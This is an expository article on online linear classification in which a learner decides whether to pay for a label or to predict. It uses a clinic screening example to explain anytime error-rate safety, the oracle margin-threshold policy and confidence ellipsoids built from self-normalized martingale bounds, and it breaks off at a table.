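# Confidence ellipsoids in online linear classification: deciding when to test and when to predict

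## The test-or-predict problem and its safety requirement

Online linear classification is the task of labelling cases that arrive one at a time, using a weighted sum of each case's measurements. For example, a clinic screening patients for a disease might record each patient's temperature, fatigue and blood oxygen. It can then pay for a laboratory test that reveals whether the patient has the disease, or skip the test and predict the answer from the measurements. The clinic wants to run few tests because they cost money, and to make few wrong predictions because they send sick people home and put healthy people in quarantine.

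At the start the clinic does not know how the measurements relate to the disease, so it has to learn this from the patients it tests while already making decisions about patients. One cautious approach is to keep a region of weights around the current best estimate, containing those the data have not yet ruled out. In linear models this region is usually an ellipsoid, called a confidence ellipsoid. The clinic predicts only when the answer looks safe for every set of weights in the region, and otherwise it tests.

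### The protocol

Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, set out the problem with the COVID-19 pandemic in mind. Their protocol runs for $T$ rounds, with one patient per round. In round $t$:

1. A patient arrives with a context $X_t$, a vector (an ordered list) of $d$ measurements, scaled so that its length is at most 1. The patient also has a true label $Y_t$, which is 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. The learner sees the context but not the label.
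2. The learner chooses to test ($Z_t = 1$) or to predict ($Z_t = 0$), using the context and whatever it has seen in earlier rounds.
3. If it tests, it pays for the test, sees $Y_t$ and outputs that label, so $\hat Y_t = Y_t$.
4. If it predicts, it outputs a guess $\hat Y_t$ of 0 or 1. Nobody tells it whether the guess was right.

The contexts come independently from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The test is perfect, so a tested patient never counts as an error.

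Step 4 causes most of the difficulty because the learner makes errors only on patients whose labels it never sees. A clinic that has predicted labels for 2,000 patients cannot count its wrong predictions, so it cannot directly measure the error rate it is supposed to control. Any guarantee has to come from a model of how labels depend on measurements, which the clinic fits to data from the patients it did test.

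The rule for choosing whom to test therefore also determines what data the learner gets. Suppose that the first few patients with a high temperature and normal oxygen happen to be healthy. If the clinic then predicts "healthy" for everyone like them, it may never collect the labels that would correct that prediction.

A version of this problem arises in prostate screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of PSA, a protein in the blood, exceeds a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information about cancer in men below it, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Analysts who drop the unverified patients overestimate the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it catches) and underestimate its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), according to *Missing values and inconclusive results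 in diagnostic studies*. The learner in the protocol has an advantage here because its choice to test depends only on the context, past rounds and perhaps a coin flip. Among patients with identical measurements, the tested and the untested therefore have the same chance of being sick, so a correct model of the tested patients also holds for the untested. There is no such guarantee if the model is wrong.

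Several related problems have different feedback rules, so their results do not automatically carry over. In "apple tasting", which *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 1992, a packer learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it, so the label appears for only one of the two possible predictions. In *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), the learner sees the label when it predicts and not when it declines to, which is almost the reverse of the clinic's rule. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021), by Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, does use the clinic's rule. Declining to predict there means calling on a more expensive method, such as a further medical test, and only that method reveals the label.

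### Scores, margins and the separator

Take two measurements, temperature and the shortfall in blood oxygen, each rescaled so that zero is a borderline value. Suppose the true weights are $\theta^* = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. The score of a patient is the inner product of the context and the weights: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. A patient with context $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ has the score

$$x^\top \theta^* = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.70.$$

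The margin is the absolute value of the score. All contexts with a score of zero lie on the line $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 = 0$, which splits the plane into a side with positive scores and a side with negative ones. With three measurements the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. The vector $\theta^*$ determines where this boundary lies, so it is called the separator here. Baharav and colleagues assume throughout that $\theta^*$ has length 1, as it does in the example, so the margin is the patient's distance from the boundary.

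The score has to be turned into a chance of being sick, and two models for doing so recur in this field. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009), in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, and Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, let the probability rise in a straight line with the score:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1 + x^\top\theta^*}{2}.$$

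Both papers write the labels as $-1$ and $+1$, which makes the expected label equal to the score. Baharav and colleagues use the logistic model instead, in which the probability follows an S-shaped curve:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \mu(x^\top\theta^*) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-x^\top\theta^*)}.$$

Here is what the two models give for three patients under the example separator:

| Context | Score | Margin | Chance of being sick, linear | Chance of being sick, logistic |
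|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| (0.5, −0.3) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| (−0.6, −0.4) | −0.68 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

In either model the best prediction is 1 when the score is positive and 0 when it is negative. The chance that this prediction is wrong falls as the margin $m$ grows, and equals $(1-m)/2$ in the linear model and $1/(1+e^{m})$ in the logistic model. The margin is at most 1 because the context and the separator each have length at most 1. At a margin of 1, the chance of error is zero in the linear model but still 27% in the logistic model, so with this scaling a logistic prediction is risky for every patient.

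Because of this noise, the learner may still need tests after it knows the separator. A clinic, for example, may have to keep testing borderline patients for as long as it is open. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem without this noise. There, the region in which a case falls completely determines its label, and the learner calls the expert only because it does not yet know where the regions end.

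### What safety requires

The clinic chooses two numbers in advance. The first, $\alpha$, is the largest share of wrong outputs it will accept, say 5%. The second, $\delta$, is the probability with which it will tolerate breaking that limit. Write $W_n$ for the number of wrong outputs among the first $n$ patients, that is, the number of rounds up to $n$ in which $\hat Y_t$ differs from $Y_t$. Baharav and colleagues call an algorithm $(\alpha, \delta)$-safe if

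$$P\left(\frac{W_n}{n} \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } n = 1, \dots, T\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over which patients arrive, their labels, and any random choices the learner makes. If many clinics ran the same algorithm independently with $\delta = 0.05$, the error share should ever exceed $\alpha$ in no more than about one in twenty of them.

The error share is calculated over all patients, including those the clinic tested. Suppose a clinic tests 850 of 1,000 patients, predicts for the other 150 and gets 45 of those wrong. Its error share is 4.5%, which is within a 5% limit, but 30% of its predictions are wrong. The definition limits the clinic's overall error rate but gives much less protection to an individual whom the clinic decides not to test, which matters for any use in medicine.

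The words "for every" make the requirement strict at the beginning. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one wrong output among the first 19 patients is a breach, since 1/19 is more than 5%. The second error may come no earlier than round 40, and the third no earlier than round 60. A new learner has the least data in these early rounds, so it has to begin by testing almost everyone.

A weaker requirement would limit only the expected error share after the last round:

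$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{W_T}{T}\right] \le \alpha.$$

A limit on the expected share of errors over the whole run doesn't restrict when errors occur, so a clinic with 1,000 patients and a 5% limit could misdiagnose the first 50, make no further errors and still comply. It also allows bad runs as long as good runs balance them. Baharav and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show how weak this guarantee is. The inequality bounds the probability that the share reaches $\alpha$ by the expected share divided by $\alpha$. If the expected share equals $\alpha$, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. To lower the bound to $\delta$, the clinic would have to aim for an expected share of $\alpha\delta$, or 0.25% when both numbers are 5%. In their simulations, the oracle policy, a threshold rule for a learner who already knows $\theta^*$ and the distribution of contexts, meets the limit in expectation,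 but its actual error share fluctuates around $\alpha$ and often exceeds it.

How much the course of the run matters depends on the application. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, compare a learner that only needs a low final error with a student whose exercises do not count, provided the exam goes well. In medicine there is no practice period, since each patient needs a diagnosis. (The conference slides of Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) print the constraint for the final round only, but they go on to state the result as "anytime" safety, which matches the paper's stricter definition.)

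### Excess tests

Safety on its own is easy to achieve. A clinic that tests every patient makes no errors, so it is $(\alpha, \delta)$-safe for any choice of the two numbers. It has also learned nothing that saves it a single test. To rule out this solution, Baharav and colleagues compare the learner's tests with those of the oracle policy, which tests a fixed share $p^*$ of patients on average. The number of excess tests, which they call safe regret, is

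$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (Z_t - p^*)\right].$$

The comparison is demanding for the learner because it starts with no knowledge and must respect the limit at every round, while the fully informed oracle policy must respect it only in expectation.

Testing everyone produces $(1 - p^*)T$ excess tests, which grows in proportion to the number of patients, $T$. If $p^* = 0.7$, that is 3,000 excess tests for 10,000 patients and 300,000 for a million, or 0.3 per patient in both cases. If an algorithm's excess were instead $10\sqrt{T}$, it would run 1,000 excess tests on the first 10,000 patients and 10,000 on the first million, so the excess per patient would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. SCOUT, the algorithm that Baharav and colleagues propose, stays safe while its excess grows at order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

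Two other approaches balance errors against tests without requiring the learner to keep its error rate below a fixed limit throughout. Cui and colleagues combine both into one total, to which each mistake adds 1 and each label adds $\Delta$. A learner minimizing this total may accept errors to avoid requesting labels. They note that a learner that looks only one step ahead never requests a label when $\Delta$ is above 1/2, because a random guess adds only 1/2 on average. Gangrade and colleagues count mistakes and excess abstentions separately ("abstention" is their term for using the expensive method) and prove bounds on how fast each can grow. A hospital that has promised its regulator an error rate under 5% needs a fixed limit like the one Baharav and colleagues impose.

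### Three meanings of "mistake"

Papers on this subject use "mistake" and "error" for different events, so readers can easily misread a guarantee about one event as a guarantee about another.

A *wrong label* is an output that differs from the patient's true label, and $W_n$ in the safety definition counts these. Even the best prediction can be a wrong label. For the patient with score 0.70 in the table, the best prediction is "sick", but under the logistic model this patient is healthy with probability about 1/3.

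A *disagreement with the best linear rule* occurs when the learner's estimate puts a patient on the opposite side of the boundary from where $\theta^*$ puts them. Dekel and colleagues, like Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues before them, measure regret as the learner's chance of a wrong label minus the chance under the best rule, summed over the rounds. In the linear model, a disagreement on a patient with margin $m$ raises the chance of a wrong label from $(1-m)/2$ to $(1+m)/2$, which adds exactly $m$ to the regret. For the patient with score 0.06, that is only 0.06. Their measure also differs from the clinic's in that the learner predicts before deciding whether to ask for the label, and the prediction counts toward the regret even if it asks.

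A run has a *breach of the limit* if the share of wrong labels rises above $\alpha$ at any round, so a run can contain hundreds of wrong labels without a breach.

When labels have no noise, a prediction is wrong only if it disagrees with the best linear rule, so a learner that has found the boundary can stop testing. With logistic labels, a prediction can agree with that rule and still be wrong. For example, a clinic that knows $\theta^*$ exactly and predicts for every patient never disagrees with the best linear rule, but each of its predictions has at least a 27% chance of being wrong. Under a 5% limit, it has a more than 99% chance of exceeding the limit within its first 19 patients. To comply, it would have to keep testing patients for whom it already knew the best prediction.

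## The best testing rule when the model is known

A clinic that knows the separator still has to choose which patients to test. If the error limit applies only in expectation, the best choice is to test every patient whose margin is at or below a fixed threshold and predict for everyone else. This oracle policy is the benchmark for counting excess tests.

### Filling a knapsack with predictions

Recall that under the logistic model, the best prediction for a patient with context $x$ is wrong with probability

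$$e(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(|x^\top\theta^*|)}.$$

Each prediction saves one test, whoever the patient is, but predictions for patients with small margins use up more of the permitted errors.

Baharav and colleagues treat the choice as a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load possible and may take part of an item. Here the items are patients, each with a value of 1 for the test saved and a weight of $e(x)$. The capacity is the expected number of errors that the limit allows. Since all the items have the same value, the best method is to pack the lightest first, which means skipping the test for the patients with the lowest $e(x)$.

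Take five patients and a limit of $\alpha = 0.15$, which allows $5 \times 0.15 = 0.75$ expected errors:

| Margin | Chance that a prediction is wrong | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.289 | 0.289 | predict |
| 0.70 | 0.332 | 0.621 | predict |
| 0.40 | 0.401 | 0.750 | predict with probability 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.450 | 0.750 | test |
| 0.05 | 0.488 | 0.750 | test |

The clinic predicts for 2.32 patients on average. If it started from the bottom of the table instead, it would make only 1.58 predictions for the same 0.75 errors.

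A short proof covers the general case. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a rule predicts for a patient with context $x$. The clinic wants to maximise $\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)]$ while keeping $\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)e(X)]$ at or below $\alpha$. Let $\eta^*$ be the rule that predicts exactly when $e(x)$ is below some cut-off $c$, with $c$ chosen so that the rule uses the whole allowance $\alpha$. For any other rule $\eta$ that respects the limit,

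$$(\eta^*(x) - \eta(x))\,(c - e(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

because $\eta^*$ is 1 where the second factor is positive and 0 elsewhere. Averaging over patients and rearranging gives

$$c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\eta^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta]\big) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\eta^* e] - \mathbb{E}[\eta e] \ \ge\ \alpha - \alpha = 0,$$

so no other rule predicts more often. Since $e(x)$ depends only on the margin and falls as the margin grows, a cut-off on $e(x)$ is the same thing as a threshold on the margin.

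This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) applies the lemma to classifiers that may output several labels when a case is unclear. With two classes, outputting both labels leaves the case undecided, as testing does here. The paper's best classifier outputs both labels when the less likely one is still probable enough.

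Using data from earlier patients does not help a clinic that already knows $\theta^*$. New patients arrive independently of the past, so the expected numbers of tests and errors depend only on how often the clinic predicts at each $x$, averaged over the rounds. That average is itself a rule $\eta(x)$, so the proof also covers clinics that use past data.

The third patient in the table needed a coin flip because the allowance ran out partway through. This also happens in a large population if many patients share exactly the same margin. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the probability with which the rule should accept such borderline cases. Refusing to randomise can lead to much more abstention. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, set separate error limits for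 the two classes. They construct a case in which the best rule that may reach the limits abstains on no one, but every deterministic rule available to the learner that stays strictly below both limits abstains on everyone. Baharav and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that contexts have a density, which makes the chance of landing exactly on the threshold zero.

### The oracle threshold and the oracle test rate

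To find the threshold, the clinic needs to know how many errors each possible threshold would produce. For a separator $\theta$, a context distribution $P$ and a threshold $\tau$, Baharav and colleagues define

$$p_{\text{err}}(\theta, P, \tau) = \int \frac{1}{1 + \exp(|x^\top\theta|)}\ \mathbb{1}\{|x^\top\theta| > \tau\}\ P(dx).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for patients whose margin exceeds $\tau$ and 0 for the rest, whom the clinic tests. The integral is therefore the expected share of wrong outputs among all patients, if $\theta$ were the true separator. The oracle threshold is the smallest one that meets the limit, and the oracle test rate is the share of patients at or below it:

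$$\tau^* = \min\{\tau \in [0,1] : p_{\text{err}}(\theta^*, P, \tau) \le \alpha\}, \qquad p^* = P\big(|x^\top\theta^*| \le \tau^*\big).$$

Baharav and colleagues assume that the density of contexts is positive everywhere in the unit ball. Raising $\tau$ then always removes some predictions, so $p_{\text{err}}$ falls continuously and reaches zero at $\tau = 1$. If predicting for everyone would exceed the error limit $\alpha$, exactly one threshold, strictly between 0 and 1, makes the expected error equal $\alpha$. Otherwise, the oracle policy never tests and $p^*$ is zero, a case their analysis excludes.

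The threshold depends on $P$ as well as on $\theta^*$. Two clinics with the same separator but different patients will generally need different thresholds, because the one with more clear-cut cases uses up its allowance at a higher margin. A learner therefore has to estimate both the separator and the distribution of patients.

### Patients spread evenly over a disk

Suppose each patient has two measurements and the contexts are uniform on the unit disk. The contexts with a given score $u$ form a chord of the disk at right angles to $\theta^*$, with length $2\sqrt{1-u^2}$. Two such chords have margin $u$, one on each side of the boundary, and the disk has area $\pi$. The margin therefore has density

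$$f(u) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sqrt{1 - u^2}, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1,$$

and the two quantities that the clinic needs are

$$p_{\text{err}}(\tau) = \int_\tau^1 \frac{f(u)}{1 + e^{u}}\,du, \qquad P(\text{margin} \le \tau) = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\tau\sqrt{1-\tau^2} + \arcsin\tau\right).$$

At $\tau = 0$ the clinic predicts for everyone and is wrong 39.7% of the time. Solving $p_{\text{err}}(\tau) = \alpha$ numerically for two limits gives:

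| Limit $\alpha$ | Threshold $\tau^*$ | Share tested $p^*$ | Share predicted | Share of predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.575 | 68.9% | 31.1% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 0.726 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 30% |

So even with full knowledge of the model, the clinic tests more than two thirds of its patients to keep its expected error at 10%. Choosing patients by margin helps only moderately. A clinic that picked patients for prediction at random would be wrong on 39.7% of them, so a 10% limit would let it predict for 25% of all patients, compared with 31% under the threshold rule. The gain is small because the chance of error ranges only from 27% at a margin of 1 to 50% on the boundary.

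More measurements can make the problem harder. When contexts are uniform in a higher-dimensional ball, most are nearly at right angles to $\theta^*$ and so have small margins. With eight measurements and a limit of 10%, the threshold falls to about 0.37, but the oracle policy tests about 73% of patients.

The threshold also determines how many more tests the clinic needs to avoid one more error. At $\tau^* = 0.575$, the prediction for a borderline patient is wrong with probability 0.36, so the clinic needs about $1/0.36 = 2.8$ more tests to remove one expected error. At the 5% limit, it needs about 3.1.

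The same number, 0.36, connects the oracle policy to an older rule, which Franc and colleagues trace to Chow's work in 1970. Chow assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong label and a fixed penalty to declining to predict. The best rule declines whenever the chance of error exceeds the penalty for declining. A clinic that counts a test as 0.36 of an error would therefore behave exactly like the oracle policy at $\alpha = 0.10$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a 0.2 penalty for declining, where the classifier gives a label only if that label's probability is above 0.8. No label is ever that probable in the clinic's model, so Chow's rule would test everyone at that penalty.

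### The error floor

Because no margin exceeds 1, every prediction is wrong with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e} \approx 0.269.$$

If a rule predicts for a share $q$ of patients, its expected error is therefore at least $0.269\,q$. To stay within the limit it needs

$$q \le \alpha(1+e) \approx 3.72\,\alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0.10$, no rule based on the measurements can predict for more than about 37% of patients on average, whatever the distribution of contexts. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the cap is about 19%. The disk comes fairly close, at 31% and 16.5%. A clinic could reach the caps only if enough of its patients had margins very close to 1.

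The floor comes from the scaling and need not hold for real diseases. A separator of length 5 would allow scores up to 5, which would lower the smallest chance of error to 0.7%. With length 1, the model gives every patient a chance of being sick between 27% and 73%, so it cannot describe a screening programme where most people are almost certainly healthy, which is where one would expect to save the most tests.

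Because of the floor, it matters that the limit counts errors over all patients. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes two measures of risk. The "marginal deployment risk", which $\alpha$ limits here, is the expected error when cases left to others count as zero. The "selective deployment risk" is the average error per prediction used. The paper recommends the marginal measure when there is a fixed limit on total error, and the selective one when only low-risk cases should get a prediction.

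In the clinic's model, every prediction has at least a 27% chance of error, so a 5% error limit on each prediction would rule out predicting. Applying the same limit to the error rate over all patients allows some predictions, because tested patients count as correct.

Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule is still a threshold on the chance of error when the limit applies to the error per accepted prediction. The threshold can be higher than the limit because safer cases bring the average down. In the disk, a limit of 32.2% per prediction produces the same rule as $\alpha = 0.10$, and that rule accepts patients whose predictions are wrong with probability up to 36%.

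Under a limit on total error, the errors can also fall mostly on the sick or mostly on the healthy. Sadinle and colleagues give an example in which 95% of cases belong to one class. A classifier that always outputs that class is wrong only 5% of the time, but it misses every member of the other class. For this reason, Kalan and colleagues set a separate limit for each class. In the disk, the two classes are mirror images, so the problem does not arise.

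### Why the oracle policy is not safe

The oracle policy meets its limit on average, but $(\alpha, \delta)$-safety concerns the share of errors a clinic actually experiences. When $p^*$ is above zero, each output is wrong with probability exactly $\alpha$, independently of the others, so the number of wrong outputs $W_n$ is binomial with mean $\alpha n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n\alpha(1-\alpha)}$.

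With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 patients, the number of wrong outputs has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7. The clinic ends with more than 50 wrong outputs in about 46% of runs. After 10,000 patients, the error share is usually within half a percentage point of 5%, but it still exceeds 5% in nearly half of runs because the policy's expected error rate equals the limit, leaving no margin for random variation.

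The requirement that the limit hold at every round makes this much worse. With probability $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%, the oracle policy makes an error among the first 19 patients, which is already a breach. The difference $W_n - \alpha n$ is a random walk with no drift, so it eventually rises above zero with probability 1, even at clinics that get through the early rounds. Over a long enough run, the oracle policy therefore fails the safety requirement for any $\delta$ below 1.

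A clinic could respond by aiming for a lower expected error, such as the 0.25% that Markov's inequality requires when $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%. In the disk, a clinic with that target must test 99.1% of its patients instead of 83.5%, which loses almost all of the savings. Even then, the inequality applies to only one round chosen in advance.

Markov's inequality gives such a poor result because it uses only the average error share and the fact that the share cannot be negative. It would hold even if all the errors came together in a few disastrous runs. The oracle policy's errors are independent, so large deviations from the average are rare in long runs. Hoeffding's inequality takes advantage of this. For a policy whose outputs are wrong with probability $\alpha' < \alpha$, it gives

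$$P\left(\frac{W_n}{n} \ge \alpha\right) \le \exp\!\big(-2n(\alpha - \alpha')^2\big).$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and a 5% chance of failure, a target of $\alpha' = 3.8\%$ is low enough. The clinic in the disk then tests about 87% of its patients, which is less than four percentage points above the oracle policy. This calculation covers only the final round and assumes the clinic knows $\theta^*$ and $P$. To cover every round, SCOUT uses a reduced target $\alpha_t$ that rises towards $\alpha$ as patients accumulate.

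## How a confidence ellipsoid bounds the score of a new point

A clinic that does not know $\theta^*$ has to estimate it from the patients it has tested and allow for the error in that estimate when the next patient arrives. A confidence ellipsoid bounds this error for every possible patient at once.

The derivation is simplest in the linear model, where the label $y$ is $+1$ for sick and $-1$ for healthy, and the expected label is the score. Logistic labels change the estimate and the size of the ellipsoid, but the ellipsoid bounds a new patient's score in the same way.

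### The estimate and the design matrix

The clinic looks for weights whose scores fit the labels it has seen. It chooses the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{s \le t} Z_s\,(y_s - X_s^\top\theta)^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

Since $Z_s$ is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest, untested patients drop out. The last term, with a constant $\lambda > 0$ that the clinic picks in advance, pulls the weights towards zero and keeps the estimate stable when there are few labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives the regularised least-squares estimate:

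$$\hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1}\sum_{s \le t} Z_s\,y_s X_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s \le t} Z_s\,X_s X_s^\top.$$

The matrix $V_t$ is the design matrix. Suppose the clinic has tested three patients with contexts $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.5, -0.3)$ and $(-0.6, -0.4)$, and only the first was sick. With $\lambda = 1$,

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1.86 & 0.34 \\ 0.34 & 1.50 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sum y_s X_s = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 1.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 \\ 0.76 \end{pmatrix}.$$

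If the true separator is $(0.6, 0.8)$, as in the earlier example, the second weight is already close and the first is not. Without the $\lambda$ term the estimate would be $(-0.34, 2.63)$, which is much worse.

The design matrix also provides a way to measure how far apart two separators are. For a vector $v$, write $\|v\|_V = \sqrt{v^\top V v}$. Then

$$\|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t}^2 = \lambda\|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|^2 + \sum_{s \le t} Z_s\big(X_s^\top\theta - X_s^\top\hat\theta_t\big)^2.$$

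Apart from the $\lambda$ term, this is the sum of the squared differences between the scores that $\theta$ and $\hat\theta_t$ give to the tested patients. If the two separators give different scores only to a kind of patient the clinic has hardly tested, they are close in this distance even when their weights are very different.

The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all $\theta$ with $\|\theta - \hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \le B_t$. It is shorter in directions where the clinic has tested more patients. We still need to find a radius $B_t$ large enough for the ellipsoid to contain $\theta^*$ with high probability.

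### Why textbook intervals fail

In a textbook regression, the contexts do not depend on the labels. The ordinary least-squares estimate is then approximately normal around the true value in large samples, according to *Accurate Inference for Adaptive Linear Models* (2017), so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. A clinic that uses earlier labels to decide whom to test next cannot rely on this interval.

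For example, suppose that half of all patients with a certain context are sick. The clinic tests one of them. If that patient is healthy, it stops testing this group, and if the patient is sick, it tests one more. Half the time it records a sickness rate of 0%, a quarter of the time 50%, and a quarter of the time 100%. The average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. Each test result is accurate, but the clinic stops early when its estimate is too low, so no later result corrects the error. The standard derivation also fails, because a second test takes place only if the first patient was sick.

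The same problem appears in a larger simulation, with 950 samples, in *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023). An algorithm used past data to choose the next covariates, and standard intervals covered the true parameter consistently less often than they should have. According to *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021), Lai and Wei proved that the estimate is still asymptotically normal if the design matrix settles into a non-random pattern as data accumulate. They also gave an example where the matrix does not settle and the estimate is not asymptotically normal.

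A second difficulty would arise even if the clinic tested everyone. A 95% interval has a 95% chance of covering the truth in one round chosen in advance, but the clinic needs its interval to cover the truth in every round. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an interval that extends a fixed number of standard errors on each side will eventually miss the truth.

*Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) solves both problems with one bound. The paper studies linear bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees a noisy reward whose average is linear in the action's features. It names three earlier papers that contain errors because they overlook how past data influence later choices.

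### Deriving the radius

Let $\varepsilon_s = y_s - X_s^\top\theta^*$ be the noise in a label, meaning the difference between the label and its expected value. Given the patient's context and everything that happened before, the noise has mean zero. It also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{a\varepsilon_s}\big] \le e^{a^2R^2/2} \quad \text{for every number } a,$$

a condition called $R$-sub-Gaussian, which rules out frequent large values. Any mean-zero noise within an interval of length $2R$ satisfies it. Labels of $\pm 1$ are 2 apart, so $R = 1$ for the clinic.

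Write $S_t = \sum_{s\le t} Z_s\,\varepsilon_s X_s$ for the accumulated noise. Substituting $y_s = X_s^\top\theta^* + \varepsilon_s$ into the estimate gives

$$\hat\theta_t - \theta^* = V_t^{-1}\big(S_t - \lambda\theta^*\big).$$

The error therefore has a part due to noise and a part due to the pull towards zero. The second part is easy to bound, so most of the proof concerns $S_t$.

**An exponential supermartingale.** Fix any vector $u$ and define

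$$M_t(u) = \exp\Big(\frac{u^\top S_t}{R} - \frac12\sum_{s\le t} Z_s\,(u^\top X_s)^2\Big).$$

This process starts at 1, and each test multiplies it by $\exp(a\varepsilon_s/R - a^2/2)$, where $a = u^\top X_s$. By the sub-Gaussian condition, this factor is at most 1 on average. For example, for a patient on the boundary, with $a = 1$ and $R = 1$, the factor is 1.65 or 0.22 with equal probability, which averages 0.94. The process is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value.

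$M_t(u)$ is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that noise will accumulate in direction $u$. The odds never favour the gambler. The choice of patients does not improve them, because the clinic decides whom to test before it sees the label, so the stake $a$ is already fixed when the label arrives. The proof therefore holds even if the clinic uses past labels to choose whom to test.

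**Averaging over a Gaussian.** Nobody knows in advance in which direction the noise will pile up. The best $u$ in hindsight depends on the labels, but the argument needs a $u$ fixed beforehand. The solution is to spread the gambler's starting money over all values of $u$, in proportion to a Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance $I/\lambda$. The total is again a supermartingale that starts at 1. In the exponent, the bets contribute $-\tfrac12 u^\top(V_t - \lambda I)u$ and the Gaussian contributes $-\tfrac12\lambda\|u\|^2$, which add up to $-\tfrac12 u^\top V_t u$. Completing the square and integrating gives

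$$\bar M_t = \sqrt{\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det V_t}}\ \exp\Big(\frac{\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}^2}{2R^2}\Big).$$

This technique is called the method of mixtures. An earlier version of the work, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), traces it to a 1970 paper by Robbins and Siegmund on Brownian motion.

By **Ville's inequality**, the probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 ever reaches $1/\delta'$ is at most $\delta'$. If the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches that level, the expected amount at the stopping time is still at most 1, so the chance of holding $1/\delta'$ or more is at most $\delta'$. Here $\delta'$ is the probability that the ellipsoid fails, which the clinic must keep below its overall tolerance $\delta$ because other estimates can fail too.

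**The radius.** With probability at least $1 - \delta'$, then, $\bar M_t$ stays below $1/\delta'$ in all rounds. Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on the noise:

$$\|S_t\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le R\sqrt{2\log\frac1{\delta'} + \log\frac{\det V_t}{\det(\lambda I)}} \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The name for this result is a self-normalised bound, because the matrix that sets the scale for the noise comes from the same contexts as the noise itself. The pull towards zero contributes $\lambda\|\theta^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, which is at most $\sqrt\lambda\,\|\theta^*\|$ since no eigenvalue of $V_t$ is below $\lambda$. If $\theta^*$ has length at most 1, adding the two parts gives

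$$\|\hat\theta_t - \theta^*\|_{V_t} \ \le\ B_t = R\sqrt{2\log\frac1{\delta'} + \log\frac{\det V_t}{\det(\lambda I)}} + \sqrt\lambda \quad \text{for all } t.$$

### What the radius depends on

The factor $R$ allows for noisier labels. The term $2\log(1/\delta')$ enlarges the radius as the required confidence rises, but its effect is modest. With two measurements, $\lambda = 1$ and 10,000 tests, cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.1% raises the largest possible radius from 5.80 to 6.55. The final $\sqrt\lambda$ accounts for the bias from pulling the weights towards zero.

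The determinant term comes from spreading the bets over all directions. Testing a patient with context $x$ multiplies $\det V$ by $1 + x^\top V^{-1}x$, so a test of an unfamiliar kind of patient adds more to the radius than another test of a familiar kind. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that after $N$ tests of patients in the unit ball,

$$\log\frac{\det V_t}{\det(\lambda I)} \le d\log\Big(1 + \frac{N}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

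The radius therefore grows very slowly, while the entries of $V_t$ can grow in proportion to $N$. The following table uses $d = 2$, $\lambda = 1$, $R = 1$ and $\delta' = 0.05$. Its last column shows roughly how far off the score of a context of length 1 could be if the clinic tested everyone and its patients were spread evenly over the unit disk.

| Tests | Radius, at most | Possible error in the score |
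|---|---|---|
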